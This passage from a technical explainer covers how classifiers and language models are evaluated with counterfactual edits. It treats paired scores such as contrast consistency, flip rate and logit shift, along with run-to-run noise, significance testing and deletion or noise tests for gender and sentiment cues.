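Two accuracies don't show how often the classifier responded to an edit, but they do set limits. Every pair falls into one of four groups: both texts right (share R), both wrong (W), only the original right (O) or only the edited text right (E). The accuracy on originals is a = R + O, the accuracy on edited texts is b = R + E, and the four shares add up to 1. Adding the accuracies gives

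a + b = 2R + O + E = R + (1 − W), and so a + b − 1 = R − W.

For the linear model, R − W = 0.80 + 0.51 − 1 = 0.31, where R is the share of pairs with both texts right and W is the share with both wrong. In the remaining pairs, a share of 1 − R − W, the model got exactly one text right. It must have given both texts the same label, because there are only two labels and the edit flips the correct one. R is at most 51%, the lower of the two accuracies, in which case W is 20% and the other 29% of pairs got the same label twice. R is at the lowest 31%, in which case W is zero and 69% of pairs got the same label twice.

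In general, the share lies between |a − b| and 1 − |a + b − 1|. The published accuracies are consistent with the linear model ignoring the edits on more than two thirds of the pairs or on fewer than a third.

The same limits apply to the flip rate for an attribute swap. Both texts have the same correct label, so a classifier that is right about only one of them must have changed its answer. Suppose an occupation classifier is right about 90% of biographies with "she" and 90% of the same biographies with "he". Its flip rate could be anything from zero to 20%. Equal accuracy for men and women is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores gender. To find out how often the answer changes, the evaluator has to compare the two answers within each pair.

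### Contrast consistency

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a paired score for label-flipping edits. Experts on ten existing datasets, often their creators, made small edits to test items, usually changing the correct answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model is right about every item. When each set is a pair, contrast consistency is R. The gender classifier gets a pair right only if it predicts "female" for "She comforted the patients" and "male" for "He comforted the patients".

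On film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the original test set, 84.2% on the edited reviews and 77.8% on consistency, so it failed on 22% of pairs. The two accuracies leave almost no room for pairs with both texts wrong, which means that nearly all the failures were pairs to which BERT gave the same label twice. (Strictly, they imply a consistency of at least 78.0%. The small discrepancy could arise if the first accuracy comes from a larger set of reviews.)

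To check whether edited texts are harder to classify, Gardner and colleagues also took the test themselves, with different people writing the edits and answering. They scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so BERT's difficulty with the edited reviews came from the model rather than the texts. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, the human score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so part of the drop in the models' scores there may be due to harder questions.

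A parser, which is a program that analyses sentence structure, was tested on phrases beginning with "with". In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser attached the phrase correctly in 46.0% of edited sentences, but it was right about both versions in only 17.3% of pairs. Although it scored 95.7% on a standard parsing test, it usually attached the phrase the same way whatever followed "with".

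A classifier that ignores the edits gets a consistency of zero, while one that guesses at random between two labels gets 25%. The chance level falls as sets grow, so comparing the consistency of pairs with that of sets of six is misleading. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a high score does not confirm that a model has learned the task, because nobody can write every relevant edit. They recommend labelling each edit by type in advance. For the gender classifier, separate scores for changed pronouns, names and nouns such as "mother" would show which of these it relies on.

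### Flip rate and the gap in probabilities

For attribute swaps, the flip rate measures unwanted changes as the share of pairs that get two different labels. It can be calculated without knowing the correct labels. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses it to test 18 language models that review call-centre conversations by answering questions such as whether the employee greeted the customer. The researchers changed names, pronouns, politeness and other details that should not have affected the answers. Average flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%, and reached 16.4% when the researchers added information about the employee's past performance.

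A classifier can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. One that answers "nurse" to every biography never flips, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that the models' fairness did not track their accuracy. After label-flipping edits the flip rate should be high, but it equals R + W, so it includes pairs on which the classifier changed its answer from one wrong label to the other. Contrast consistency is therefore the better main score for these edits.

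The flip rate also depends on the classifier's threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a change in probability from 51% to 49% counts as a flip, but a much larger change from 99% to 51% does not. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, avoided this by comparing the probabilities themselves. Their toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their requirement, counterfactual token fairness, is that the probabilities f(x) and f(x′) differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every text x and every version x′ in which one identity term replaces another. To score a classifier, they averaged |f(x) − f(x′)| over the swaps for each text and then over all texts.

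The average gap for harmless forum comments of up to ten words was 0.140. For toxic comments it was 0.241, but some of that gap is legitimate, because "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" is not. The score is suitable only for swaps that don't change the correct label, so Garg and colleagues concentrated on the harmless comments.

They also trained a "blind" classifier, for which a program replaced 35 identity terms with a single placeholder. Its gap on those terms was therefore zero, yet it gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a 61% probability of being toxic. On identity terms outside the list, its gap was 0.090, almost the same as the ordinary classifier's 0.091. A perfect score on one list of words does not carry over to others, so an evaluator should include terms that the developers are unlikely to have used in training.

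### Logit shift

The logit shift of a pair is the difference between the classifier's log-odds for its two texts. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 3 at 95% and about −3 at 5%. When a probability is already near 0% or 100%, a strong additional cue in the same direction hardly changes it, but can still change the log-odds substantially because they have no upper or lower limit. The logit shift should be close to zero after an attribute swap, and large and towards the new label after a label-flipping edit.

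An evaluator can compute log-odds for a language model if the probabilities of its possible answers are available. Matton and colleagues asked models to reply "A" or "B" and compared the scores of the two letters. Models without further training may prefer one letter, so they asked twice, with the letters swapped the second time, and averaged the results. For models that return only text, the flip rate may be the best available score.

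An evaluator should report both the average signed shift and the average size of the shift. If "He" lowers the log-odds of "nurse" in some biographies and raises them equally in others, the signed average is zero even though the pronoun affects the score. The average size can overstate the pronoun's effect, because it is positive even when the changes are random.

| Score | After a label-flipping edit | After an attribute swap |
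|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each half | Both should be high | Both should be high, but equal values do not rule out flips |
| Contrast consistency | Best main score; should be high | Combines unwanted flips with ordinary errors |
| Flip rate | Should be high, but counts pairs with both texts wrong | Best simple score; should be near zero |
| Gap in probabilities | Unsuitable without a direction | Should be near zero |
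| Logit shift | Should be large, towards the new label | Should be near zero |

### Varying the pronoun and the context separately

Changing one property cannot measure reliance on another. To compare the pronoun with the context, an evaluator needs four texts, combining each pronoun with each context. Suppose the first context is "comforted the patients and adjusted their pillows" and the second is "stripped the engine and replaced the gasket". A gender classifier might give these log-odds for "woman", which are invented for illustration:

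| | Nursing context | Engine-repair context |
|---|---|---|
| She | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| He | 1.0 | −2.5 |

Replacing "He" with "She" raises the log-odds by 2.0 in both contexts. Replacing engine repair with nursing raises them by 3.5 with both pronouns. But the classifier's label depends only on the sign of the log-odds. It labels both nursing sentences "woman" and both engine sentences "man", so the flip rate is zero after a pronoun swap and 100% after a context swap. The classifier correctly labels half of the "she" sentences and half of the "he" sentences, and its contrast consistency is zero.

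The pronoun moves the log-odds by 2.0, but an evaluator who saw only the zero flip rate might conclude that the classifier ignores it. The logit shift measures the pronoun's effect but not the context's effect of 3.5, because the context is the same in both texts of the pair. Swapping pronouns in more sentences would not reveal the context's effect either.

This matters most when the goal is a zero flip rate, because an occupation classifier that passes the pronoun-swap test may still rely on a stereotype cue that appears in both versions. Garg and colleagues make the same point about their blind classifier, which could still discriminate through words associated with the missing identity terms. To test whether a classifier relies on the cue, the evaluator has to change it while keeping the pronoun fixed. For an occupation classifier, the cue should be unrelated to the work, such as a stereotyped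 hobby mentioned at the end of the biography. A phrase like "comforted the patients" would be a poor choice because it is fair evidence that someone is a nurse.

Correct labels do not rule out reliance on the context either. Suppose the context effect is still 3.5 but the pronoun effect is 8.0, with log-odds of 6.0 and −2.0 for "she" and "he" in the nursing context and 2.5 and −5.5 in the engine context. All four labels are now correct. The context does not change the label when a pronoun is present, but it could decide the label for a sentence that begins with "The worker" instead.

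The sizes of the two effects in the table do not show which matters more in general, because the 3.5 comes from a single pair of contexts. Comparing teaching with accountancy would probably give a smaller number. The effects also need not be additive. If "She" raised the log-odds by 2.0 in the nursing context and by 5.0 in the engine context, the evaluator would have to report both numbers, since their average would describe neither context.

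### When the logit shift should be constant

Matton and colleagues worked out when an edit should produce the same shift in every text. Their classifiers distinguish paralegals from attorneys, and gender is the misleading cue, or shortcut. Bayes' rule says that learning someone's gender multiplies the odds of "paralegal" by the ratio of two probabilities: that a paralegal has this gender and that an attorney does. In log-odds, multiplication becomes addition:

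log-odds for the text with gender s = log-odds from the job-related content + λ(s),

where λ(s) = ln[P(s | paralegal) / P(s | attorney)].

In one training set, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men, so λ is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, for women and −2.9 for men. Editing a biography to change a man into a woman should therefore always raise the log-odds of "paralegal" by 5.9. If the shares of men were 75% and 25%, the shift would be 2.2, and if they were equal, it would be zero.

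The formula assumes that gender is independent of the job-related content among people with the same occupation, that the classifier has learned the training probabilities exactly, and that the editor changes only the gender. The independence assumption fails if, say, biographers mention family law more often for female attorneys than for male ones. The amount of information the pronoun adds then depends on the rest of the text, so the shift varies between biographies. The individual shifts are therefore worth plotting. A wide spread means that at least one assumption has failed, though it does not show which. A narrow spread does not rule out stereotypes in the context, because any cue that appears in both versions cancels out of the shift.

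Matton and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. They used the mean shift to estimate a shortcut's strength, but the results they published are for the shortcut's effect on performance, averaged over the six models. In a second task, the models judged whether a mathematical solution was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". They tested each model on data in which the association between shortcut and label matched the training data, was absent, or was reversed. The score in the table is the probability that the model ranks a random paralegal above a random attorney, or a correct solution above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

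| Task and model | Association matched | No association | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Occupation, not fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Mathematics, fine-tuned | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| Mathematics, not fine-tuned | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |

The models fine-tuned on data with the strong 95% association relied on the shortcut so heavily that they did worse than chance when it pointed to the wrong answer. Without fine-tuning, the models relied only slightly on gender, but they relied on the user's opinion almost as heavily as the fine-tuned models did.

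If the shift is constant, averaging a model's predictions over the male and female versions preserves the ranking by job-related content. The occupation results fit this well. Averaging raised the fine-tuned models' score on reversed data from 0.271 to 0.913, close to the 0.938 of models trained on balanced data, and raised accuracy from 29% to 78%. The mathematics results are less clear. For models fine-tuned only on the answers, averaging gave a score of 0.676, compared with 0.791 for balanced training. Perhaps the shortcut was so strong that fine-tuning did little to teach these models to check solutions, which averaging cannot correct.

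### Noise and significance

Because a language model's answers can vary between identical runs, some flips have nothing to do with the edit. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran six language models repeatedly on the same 16 invented patient cases. The models made six yes-or-no decisions about each case, such as whether to admit the patient. Two runs of the main model disagreed on 8.7% of decisions, and the rate for the six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The flip rates in the call-centre study lie in the same range. An evaluator can't interpret such rates without knowing how often the same system's answers change when the input stays the same.

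Let p₀ be the probability that a model answers "nurse" to the "He" version of a text, and p₁ the probability for the "She" version. Two runs on the "He" version disagree with probability 2p₀(1 − p₀), and two runs on the "She" version disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁). Bellibatlu and colleagues call these rates the instability floor. They show that the expected flip rate between the versions is the average of the two floors plus (p₁ − p₀)². Because the difference is squared, a moderate effect barely raises the flip rate above the average floor. If "She" raises the probability of "nurse" from 50% to 60%, the expected flip rate is 50%, and the average floor is 49%. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore poor evidence that the edit had no effect.

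The direction of the flips is more informative. In this example, 1,000 pairs would produce about 300 in which only the "She" version got "nurse" and about 200 in which only the "He" version did. If the pronoun had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven under that assumption, which here is about 1 in 100,000. The test needs only one run per text, but it can miss effects that go in opposite directions in different texts and cancel out.

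The same test can compare accuracy on original and edited texts, but again the published accuracies are not enough to run it. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT's accuracy was 5.2 points lower on the edited texts, or about 25 fewer correct answers across the 488 pairs. If BERT got exactly one text right in only 25 pairs, and it was always the original, chance would be an extremely unlikely explanation. But the same accuracies could also come from about 87 pairs with only the original right and 62 with only the edited text right, which would give a p-value close to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

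Reducing the noise also helps. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next word, removed all disagreement between runs in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and most of it in the fourth. A model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers on 2.3% of decisions. Taking the majority answer of five runs lowered the main model's noise floor by 39%, but this tests a five-run system instead of the one people will use.

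Confidence intervals should treat the original text as the unit. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples of the texts with replacement and recalculates the score each time. Each sample must keep both texts of a pair together, along with all pairs made from the same template or source. For their mathematics task, Matton and colleagues drew 2,000 samples of problems and kept both solutions to each problem together. Treating every answer as independent would make a test with a few contexts look far more precise than it is. In an early trial with only four cases, Bellibatlu and colleagues found a floor of 13.6%, compared with 8.7% for 16 cases, and misjudged which decisions were stable.

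A flip rate of zero also needs an interval. If none of 100 independent pairs flips, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

Comparing more than two groups introduces another error. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models identical job, loan and medical profiles under names that suggested six combinations of race and gender. In an earlier draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But even when every group gets the same treatment, the range of six randomly varying scores is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. The spread should instead be compared with the spread of six identical runs. Another remedy is a randomization test, which shuffles the group labels within each profile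 many times and checks whether the real labels produce an unusually large spread.

These two checks can disagree. After the correction, Morla and colleagues found two combinations of model and task with a wide spread but no consistent order among the groups. In four hiring conditions, the spread was unremarkable but the order was consistent, and names suggesting white men scored lowest. That effect was small, between 0.16 and 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between runs.

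### Controls for side effects of editing

A significant difference shows that the two texts affected the classifier differently, but the cause may be a side effect of the editing. Neutral control edits, such as replacing "adjusted" with "straightened", help estimate the size of that side effect. If 8% of pairs flip after a pronoun swap and 7% after a neutral edit of similar size, most of the 8% probably reflects general sensitivity to wording. Since both edits start from the same originals, McNemar's test applies again, to the texts for which only one of the two edits caused a flip.

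The test protocol of Bellibatlu and colleagues includes, as controls, an identical copy of the text, a version with a sham attribute and a version with a rare word. The copy measures noise between runs. The sham attribute can show whether a model reacts to any new description of the patient as strongly as to race or sex, and the rare word can show whether it reacts that strongly to any unfamiliar word. When an edit makes a text longer, an irrelevant addition of the same length is a useful control. Morla and colleagues applied this idea to prompts by comparing an instruction to reason step by step with an equally long instruction that did not ask for reasoning.

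Language models that rewrite whole texts cause a problem that is harder to fix. They tend to correct spelling and tidy the style whatever they are asked to change, so the rewrites differ systematically from the originals. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting twice. To test the effect of "She" and "He", the evaluator has a model rewrite the "She" text with "He", and then rewrite the result with "She" again. The evaluator compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so any tidying the model did to both cancels out.

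Reber and colleagues demonstrated the method on reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether beginning with a vowel affected the score, which it should not. In one example, the misspelt original scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening as instructed but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points. But when GPT-4o restored the original opening, the score stayed at −5.6. Over the whole dataset, comparing originals with their rewrites showed a larger false effect the more errors the researchers added, while comparing the first rewrites with the second showed an effect near zero.

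They also tested the method on an ordinary sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to see whether it scored longer reviews as more positive. Comparing long reviews with short ones produced estimates that depended heavily on how length and sentiment correlated in the sample. Both rewriting methods produced estimates near zero, but only the double rewrite produced the same estimate in every sample. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

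The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the attribute. Stereotyped rewriting violates the first assumption. If the model changes "comforted" to "examined" whenever it writes about a man and changes it back whenever it writes about a woman, the two rewrites differ in the verb as well as the pronoun, and the error remains. If it keeps "examined" in both, the comparison is fair, but the stereotype cue is gone and the pair tests a different context.

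## Removing the edited words or the context

Another approach is to remove part of the text, because swapping the edited words does not measure what the context contributes. A context-only test removes or masks the edited words and measures what a classifier can predict from the rest. An edit-only test keeps the edited words and removes the context.

In the running example, the context-only text is "comforted the patients and adjusted their pillows", and the edit-only text is "She". A good gender classifier should make a confident prediction from "She" and an uncertain one from the context, and a good occupation classifier should do the reverse. If an occupation classifier predicts "nurse" from "She" and "physician" from "He", it has learned to associate the pronoun with the job, though that association might not affect its predictions when the text describes the person's work.

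### Retraining or testing a fixed classifier

An evaluator can train a new classifier on the reduced text or give the reduced text to an existing one. A new classifier shows what can be learned from the remaining words. Only the existing classifier can show what it uses itself. The choice of test text matters too, which gives four common designs:

| Training text | Test text | What the test can show | Main weakness |
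|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | Reduced | Whether the remaining words predict the label | Says nothing about a classifier trained on whole texts |
| Reduced | Intact | Whether a rule learned from the remaining words works on whole texts | The missing words reappear in the test |
| Intact | Reduced | Whether an existing classifier can do without the missing words | The classifier has never seen such texts |
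| Intact | One part replaced by real text from another example | Whether an existing classifier responds to that part | The new combination may be unusually easy to judge |

Srikanth and Rudinger compare the first design to teaching a person from examples that lack the relevant context. That person has to rely on accidental cues, but might learn to do the task properly from whole examples.

The training set for a context-only test should contain only the original texts. If it also contains their edited versions, each context appears once with each label, so a classifier that sees only the context can't do better than chance.

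### Deleting the edited spans

Kaushik and colleagues used the second design in 2019. They took the 1,707 film reviews in their training set, cut the passages that the crowd workers had changed, trained five classifiers on the remaining text, and tested them on intact original reviews. The linear support vector machine (SVM) scored 57.8%, naive Bayes 59.1%, the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, ELMo 50.3% and BERT 49.2%. A classifier that guesses will usually score between 45% and 55% on the 488 test reviews, so the first three had learned something from the remaining text, but ELMo and BERT apparently had not.

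The remaining words also appear in the revised reviews, which express the opposite opinion, so they can't determine the sentiment by themselves. Some of them probably predicted it because they indicate genre. In linear models trained on complete reviews, "romantic" was among the strongest signs of a positive review, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" were among the strongest signs of a negative one.

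However, accidental cues may explain only part of the gain from 50% to scores of 58% to 60%, because some real opinions stayed in the training text. If a worker reversed a review by inserting "not" before "good", there was nothing to cut from the original, so "good" remained. Workers also chose which words to change, so a review with several expressions of praise may have kept some of them.

### Showing only the hypothesis

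The natural language inference data allows a cleaner test because the workers revised the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on only the hypotheses of about 500,000 original pairs. It scored 69.0% on original test pairs and 15.4% on pairs with revised premises. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35% on either set.

A score so far below chance may look like evidence of some perverse rule, but it follows from the design. Each original pair has two revised versions, one for each of the other two labels. A model that sees only the hypothesis must give the same answer to all three. If that answer is right for the original, it is wrong for both revisions. If it is wrong for the original, it is right for exactly one of the two revisions. For a model with accuracy a on the originals, the expected accuracy on the revisions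 is therefore

(1 − a)/2, which for a = 0.69 is 15.5%.

The better such a model does on the originals, the worse it must do on the revisions. A Bi-LSTM trained on only 8,300 original hypotheses scored 60.2% on the originals and 20.5% on the revisions, close to the 19.9% the formula gives. One trained only on revised pairs, in which the same hypothesis appears with different labels, scored between 32% and 35% on every test set.

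The formula also gives a benchmark for models that see both sentences. BERT, trained on the 500,000 complete pairs, scored 90.4% on the originals and 54.3% on the revised premises. It would have scored about 5% on the revisions if it had ignored the premise, so it clearly used the premise. The 36-point drop could still mean that BERT relied considerably on the hypothesis, or that the revised premises are harder to judge.

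A model can have access to both sentences without combining them. Srikanth and Rudinger gave their edited SNLI premises to a model that counts words and short phrases in the full input, and it scored 16%. The score is low partly because of how they selected the examples, but RoBERTa did far better on the same ones.

### Replacing words with noise

Deleting words is an all-or-nothing intervention. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021) instead gradually replaced words with random ones, guided by a simple model of why classifiers rely on context.

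The model has a causal feature x₁, such as the opinion words in a review, and a second feature x₂, such as words about genre. A common cause z influences both, and only x₁ affects the label y:

x₁ = bz + u₁, x₂ = cz + u₂, y = ax₁ + u_y,

where the u terms are independent random variation. Linear regression of y on both features gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight zero. Although x₂ correlates with the label, it adds nothing once x₁ is known.

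Now suppose that the regression sees x₁ only through a noisy measurement, with noise of variance s. To keep the formulas short, set a, b, c and all the other variances to 1. The weights become

weight on x₁ = 3/(3 + 2s), weight on x₂ = s/(3 + 2s).

Without noise, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. With s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and with s = 3 both are one third. As the noise grows without limit, the weight on x₁ goes to 0 and the weight on x₂ goes to 0.5. The correlated feature, x₂, gains weight because it contains some information about the part of x₁ that the noise has hidden.

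Noise on x₂ has the opposite effect. If s = 3 and x₂ also gets noise of variance 3, the weight on x₁ rises from one third to 0.375 and the weight on x₂ falls from one third to 0.125. If x₁ is measured perfectly, noise on x₂ doesn't change the weights, because the weight on x₂ is already zero.

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network trained on limited data represents words imperfectly, which has an effect similar to measurement noise, although written words are not literally noisy measurements. They also analyse the reverse case, in which the label causes the words, as when a reviewer's opinion determines what they write. In that case, the regression gives some weight to x₂ even without measurement noise, because x₁ is only an imperfect indicator of the opinion. Adding noise to either feature again moves weight to the other.

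The link between "awful" and a bad review should hold for kitchen appliances as well as films, but the link between "horror" and a bad review may not. The analysis therefore implies that noise in the edited words should reduce accuracy more on new kinds of text than on film reviews, while noise in the unedited words should reduce it less and might even improve it.

The researchers trained classifiers on the 1,707 original film reviews after replacing 0% to 100% of either the edited or the unedited words, then tested them on intact texts. At 100%, the classifiers could learn only from the context or only from the edited words, respectively. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, and the last three columns are for new kinds of text.

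| Classifier and training text | Film reviews | Revised film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, intact | 87.8 | 51.8 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| SVM, edited words replaced | 76.7 | 17.1 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM, unedited words replaced | 78.0 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| BERT, intact | 87.4 | 82.2 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT, edited words replaced | 69.0 | 31.8 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
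| BERT, unedited words replaced | 71.3 | 81.0 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |

The SVM results fit the prediction well. Replacing either set of words lowered accuracy on film reviews by about ten points. On the other three kinds of text, accuracy fell to roughly chance when the edited words were replaced, but rose slightly when the unedited words were replaced. The Bi-LSTM also improved on Amazon and Yelp reviews when only the edited words were left.

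The BERT results support only part of the prediction. Replacing the edited words lowered accuracy on new kinds of text more than replacing the unedited words, but replacing the unedited words did not help. Most words in a film review are unedited, so replacing them all leaves near-nonsense, which may hurt a model that uses word order more than it hurts one that counts words. With 20% or 30% of the unedited words replaced, BERT scored one to three points higher on Amazon and Yelp reviews, but changes this small are hard to trust. Replacing 10% of the words picked out by an attention mechanism should lower accuracy, yet it apparently raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 87.4% to 93.0%, so the 87.4% figure may come from a different training run.

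These results also cast doubt on part of the 2019 deletion test. BERT scored 49.2% after training on reviews with the edited passages deleted, but 69.0% when random words replaced them, so it could learn from the context. It scored 31.8% on the revised reviews, almost exactly what it would get by giving both texts of every pair the same label. The SVM's scores also differ between the two studies, at 57.8% and 76.7% after training on the context alone and 80.0% and 87.8% after training on intact reviews. Different test reviews might explain some of this, but the large differences after removal suggest that the scores depend heavily on how the words are removed.

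In a similar experiment on inference, BERT had to distinguish entailment from contradiction in SNLI pairs for which people had marked at least ten words as the reasons for the label. Replacing those words lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 71.9% on SNLI and from 75.6% to 53.3% on MNLI, which draws its sentences from more varied sources. Replacing the other words lowered accuracy to 85.4% on SNLI and 70.8% on MNLI. The selected pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, so replacing the marked words also removed more of the text.

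#### Comparison with attention and saliency

Human editing is expensive, so Kaushik and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find the same words. One method picked the words that a Bi-LSTM's attention mechanism weighted most heavily. The other used saliency, which measures how much the output would change if a word's representation changed slightly. They then repeated the noise test using these words instead of the edited ones. The results for the SVM, again in per cent, were as follows.

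| Method of choosing words | Chosen words replaced: film reviews | Chosen words replaced: Yelp | Other words replaced: film reviews | Other words replaced: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editing | 76.7 | 51.5 | 78.0 | 81.4 |
| Attention | 83.6 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Saliency | 77.5 | 72.2 | 79.1 | 78.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the edited words and the salient words. On film reviews, replacing either set lowered the SVM's score by about the same amount, so both were similarly useful. On Yelp, though, replacing the salient words lowered the score by 8 points, while replacing the edited words lowered it by 28. The salient words probably included more cues that work only for films.

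A method that correctly reported a classifier's reliance on "horror" would do badly in this test, because the test measures how well methods find words that indicate sentiment in every domain. The result therefore does not show that attention or saliency is a worse guide to what a classifier relies on. A difference between film reviews and Yelp also does not always indicate a spurious cue. Kaushik and colleagues note that an association between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews could fail for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks.

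### Biographies without gender words

The linear model implies that removing pronouns could make an occupation classifier rely more on other signs of gender. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Bias in Bios*, which introduced the biography corpus. They deleted each subject's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

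They first measured how much information about gender was left. Because a person's occupation is itself a clue, they trained on 1,000 biographies of men and 1,000 of women from each of 21 occupations. A linear classifier that recorded which words were present predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network 68.2%, against 50% for guessing. The network gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". A longer list of words to delete would have removed these obvious clues, but so many words correlated weakly with gender that deleting all of them was not feasible.

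Later models extract more information about gender from the remaining text. *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) trained RoBERTa to predict gender from the same corpus and got 99% accuracy with explicit gender words and 90% without them. The 90% isn't directly comparable with the 68.2%, because *TaCo* used the whole corpus, in which occupation helps to predict gender.

For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues then calculated the share of women whom an occupation classifier recognised correctly minus the share of men. With gender words present, the linear classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would have seen proportionally fewer women. Across occupations, the gap between women and men correlated with the share of women at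 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the classifier. After the deletions, the gaps were smaller and overall accuracy was about the same, but the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.74.

The neural network's attention weights are consistent with the linear model's prediction. When the network was trained to predict occupation without pronouns and first names, it gave more weight to the word "women" than when it was trained with them. Attention weights are indirect evidence that a model relies on a word, but the pattern appeared in every occupation.

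A gap that remains after deletion may have a cause other than stereotypes. Men and women in the same occupation may specialise in different things, and a classifier may recognise some specialisms more easily. Changing only an irrelevant stereotype cue, such as a hobby, would help separate the two explanations.

Removing a longer list of words made little difference to the gaps in a later study. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) removed a large set of gendered words and first names from the training biographies for 14 occupations. The average gap for BERT fell from 0.135 to 0.125, less than the variation between training runs. The classifier also still responded to the removed words, which BERT had already learned about in pretraining. Swapping gender words in the test biographies changed its probabilities by an average of 0.033, compared with 0.051 after ordinary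 training.

Recent language models can classify occupations without any such training, and explicit cues affect them too. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 270 biographies from each occupation, with different first names inserted. The model identified the occupation more often when the name's gender matched the stereotype, such as a man's name for a pastor. Since the rest of each biography stayed the same, this is evidence that the model relies on the name. The test did not measure the effect of stereotyped phrasing.

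In the most recent study of this kind, *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) used 8,992 letters of recommendation for an American anaesthesiology training programme. They masked the applicants' names and changed every male word on a long list to its female equivalent, so that all the letters appeared to be about women. DistilBERT's accuracy at predicting the applicant's real gender fell from 99.9% to 63.3%. Because 69% of the letters were about men, a classifier that always answered "male" would have been more accurate, though they describe the 63.3% as well above chance.

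Macro F1 is a better measure here, which combines precision and recall for each gender and gives the two genders equal weight. Always answering "male" scores about 0.41, and DistilBERT scored 0.577. It correctly identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The letters therefore contained other signs of gender, but weak ones. Words such as "humanitarian" and "delightful" pointed towards women, and "military" and "humble" towards men. When the researchers masked the most predictive nouns, verbs and adjectives and retrained DistilBERT, its score fell only to 0.55.

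### When reduced text is unlike the training text

If a classifier changes its answer after a deletion, it may have relied on the deleted words, or it may be reacting to a broken sentence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* raises this objection to giving a hypothesis alone to a model trained on premise-hypothesis pairs. If the model keeps its answer, it may be relying on the hypothesis, or it may give that answer to any incomplete input.

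Retraining on the reduced text adapts the classifier to gaps, but the evaluator is then studying a different classifier. Training and test texts can also still differ if the test texts are intact. In an extreme case from the biography study, the recurrent network trained without pronouns attended more to "she" in intact test texts than a network trained with pronouns did. It had started from pretrained word representations, in which "she" already had a meaning. An evaluator who trains on reduced texts and tests on whole ones therefore can't assume that the classifier will treat the removed words as unknown.

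Retraining can also fail outright. Alexander and colleagues replaced the telling words with a mask symbol for DistilBERT and RoBERTa, whose original training had included that symbol. Llama 2 has no such symbol, so they used its marker for unknown words. Its macro F1 then fell from 0.561 to 0.408, far more than the other models' scores, but its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.0% and its average recall was exactly 50%. A model gets these scores when it labels every letter "male". The unfamiliar markers may have prevented Llama 2 from learning anything, so its drop in F1 doesn't show how much it had relied on the telling words.

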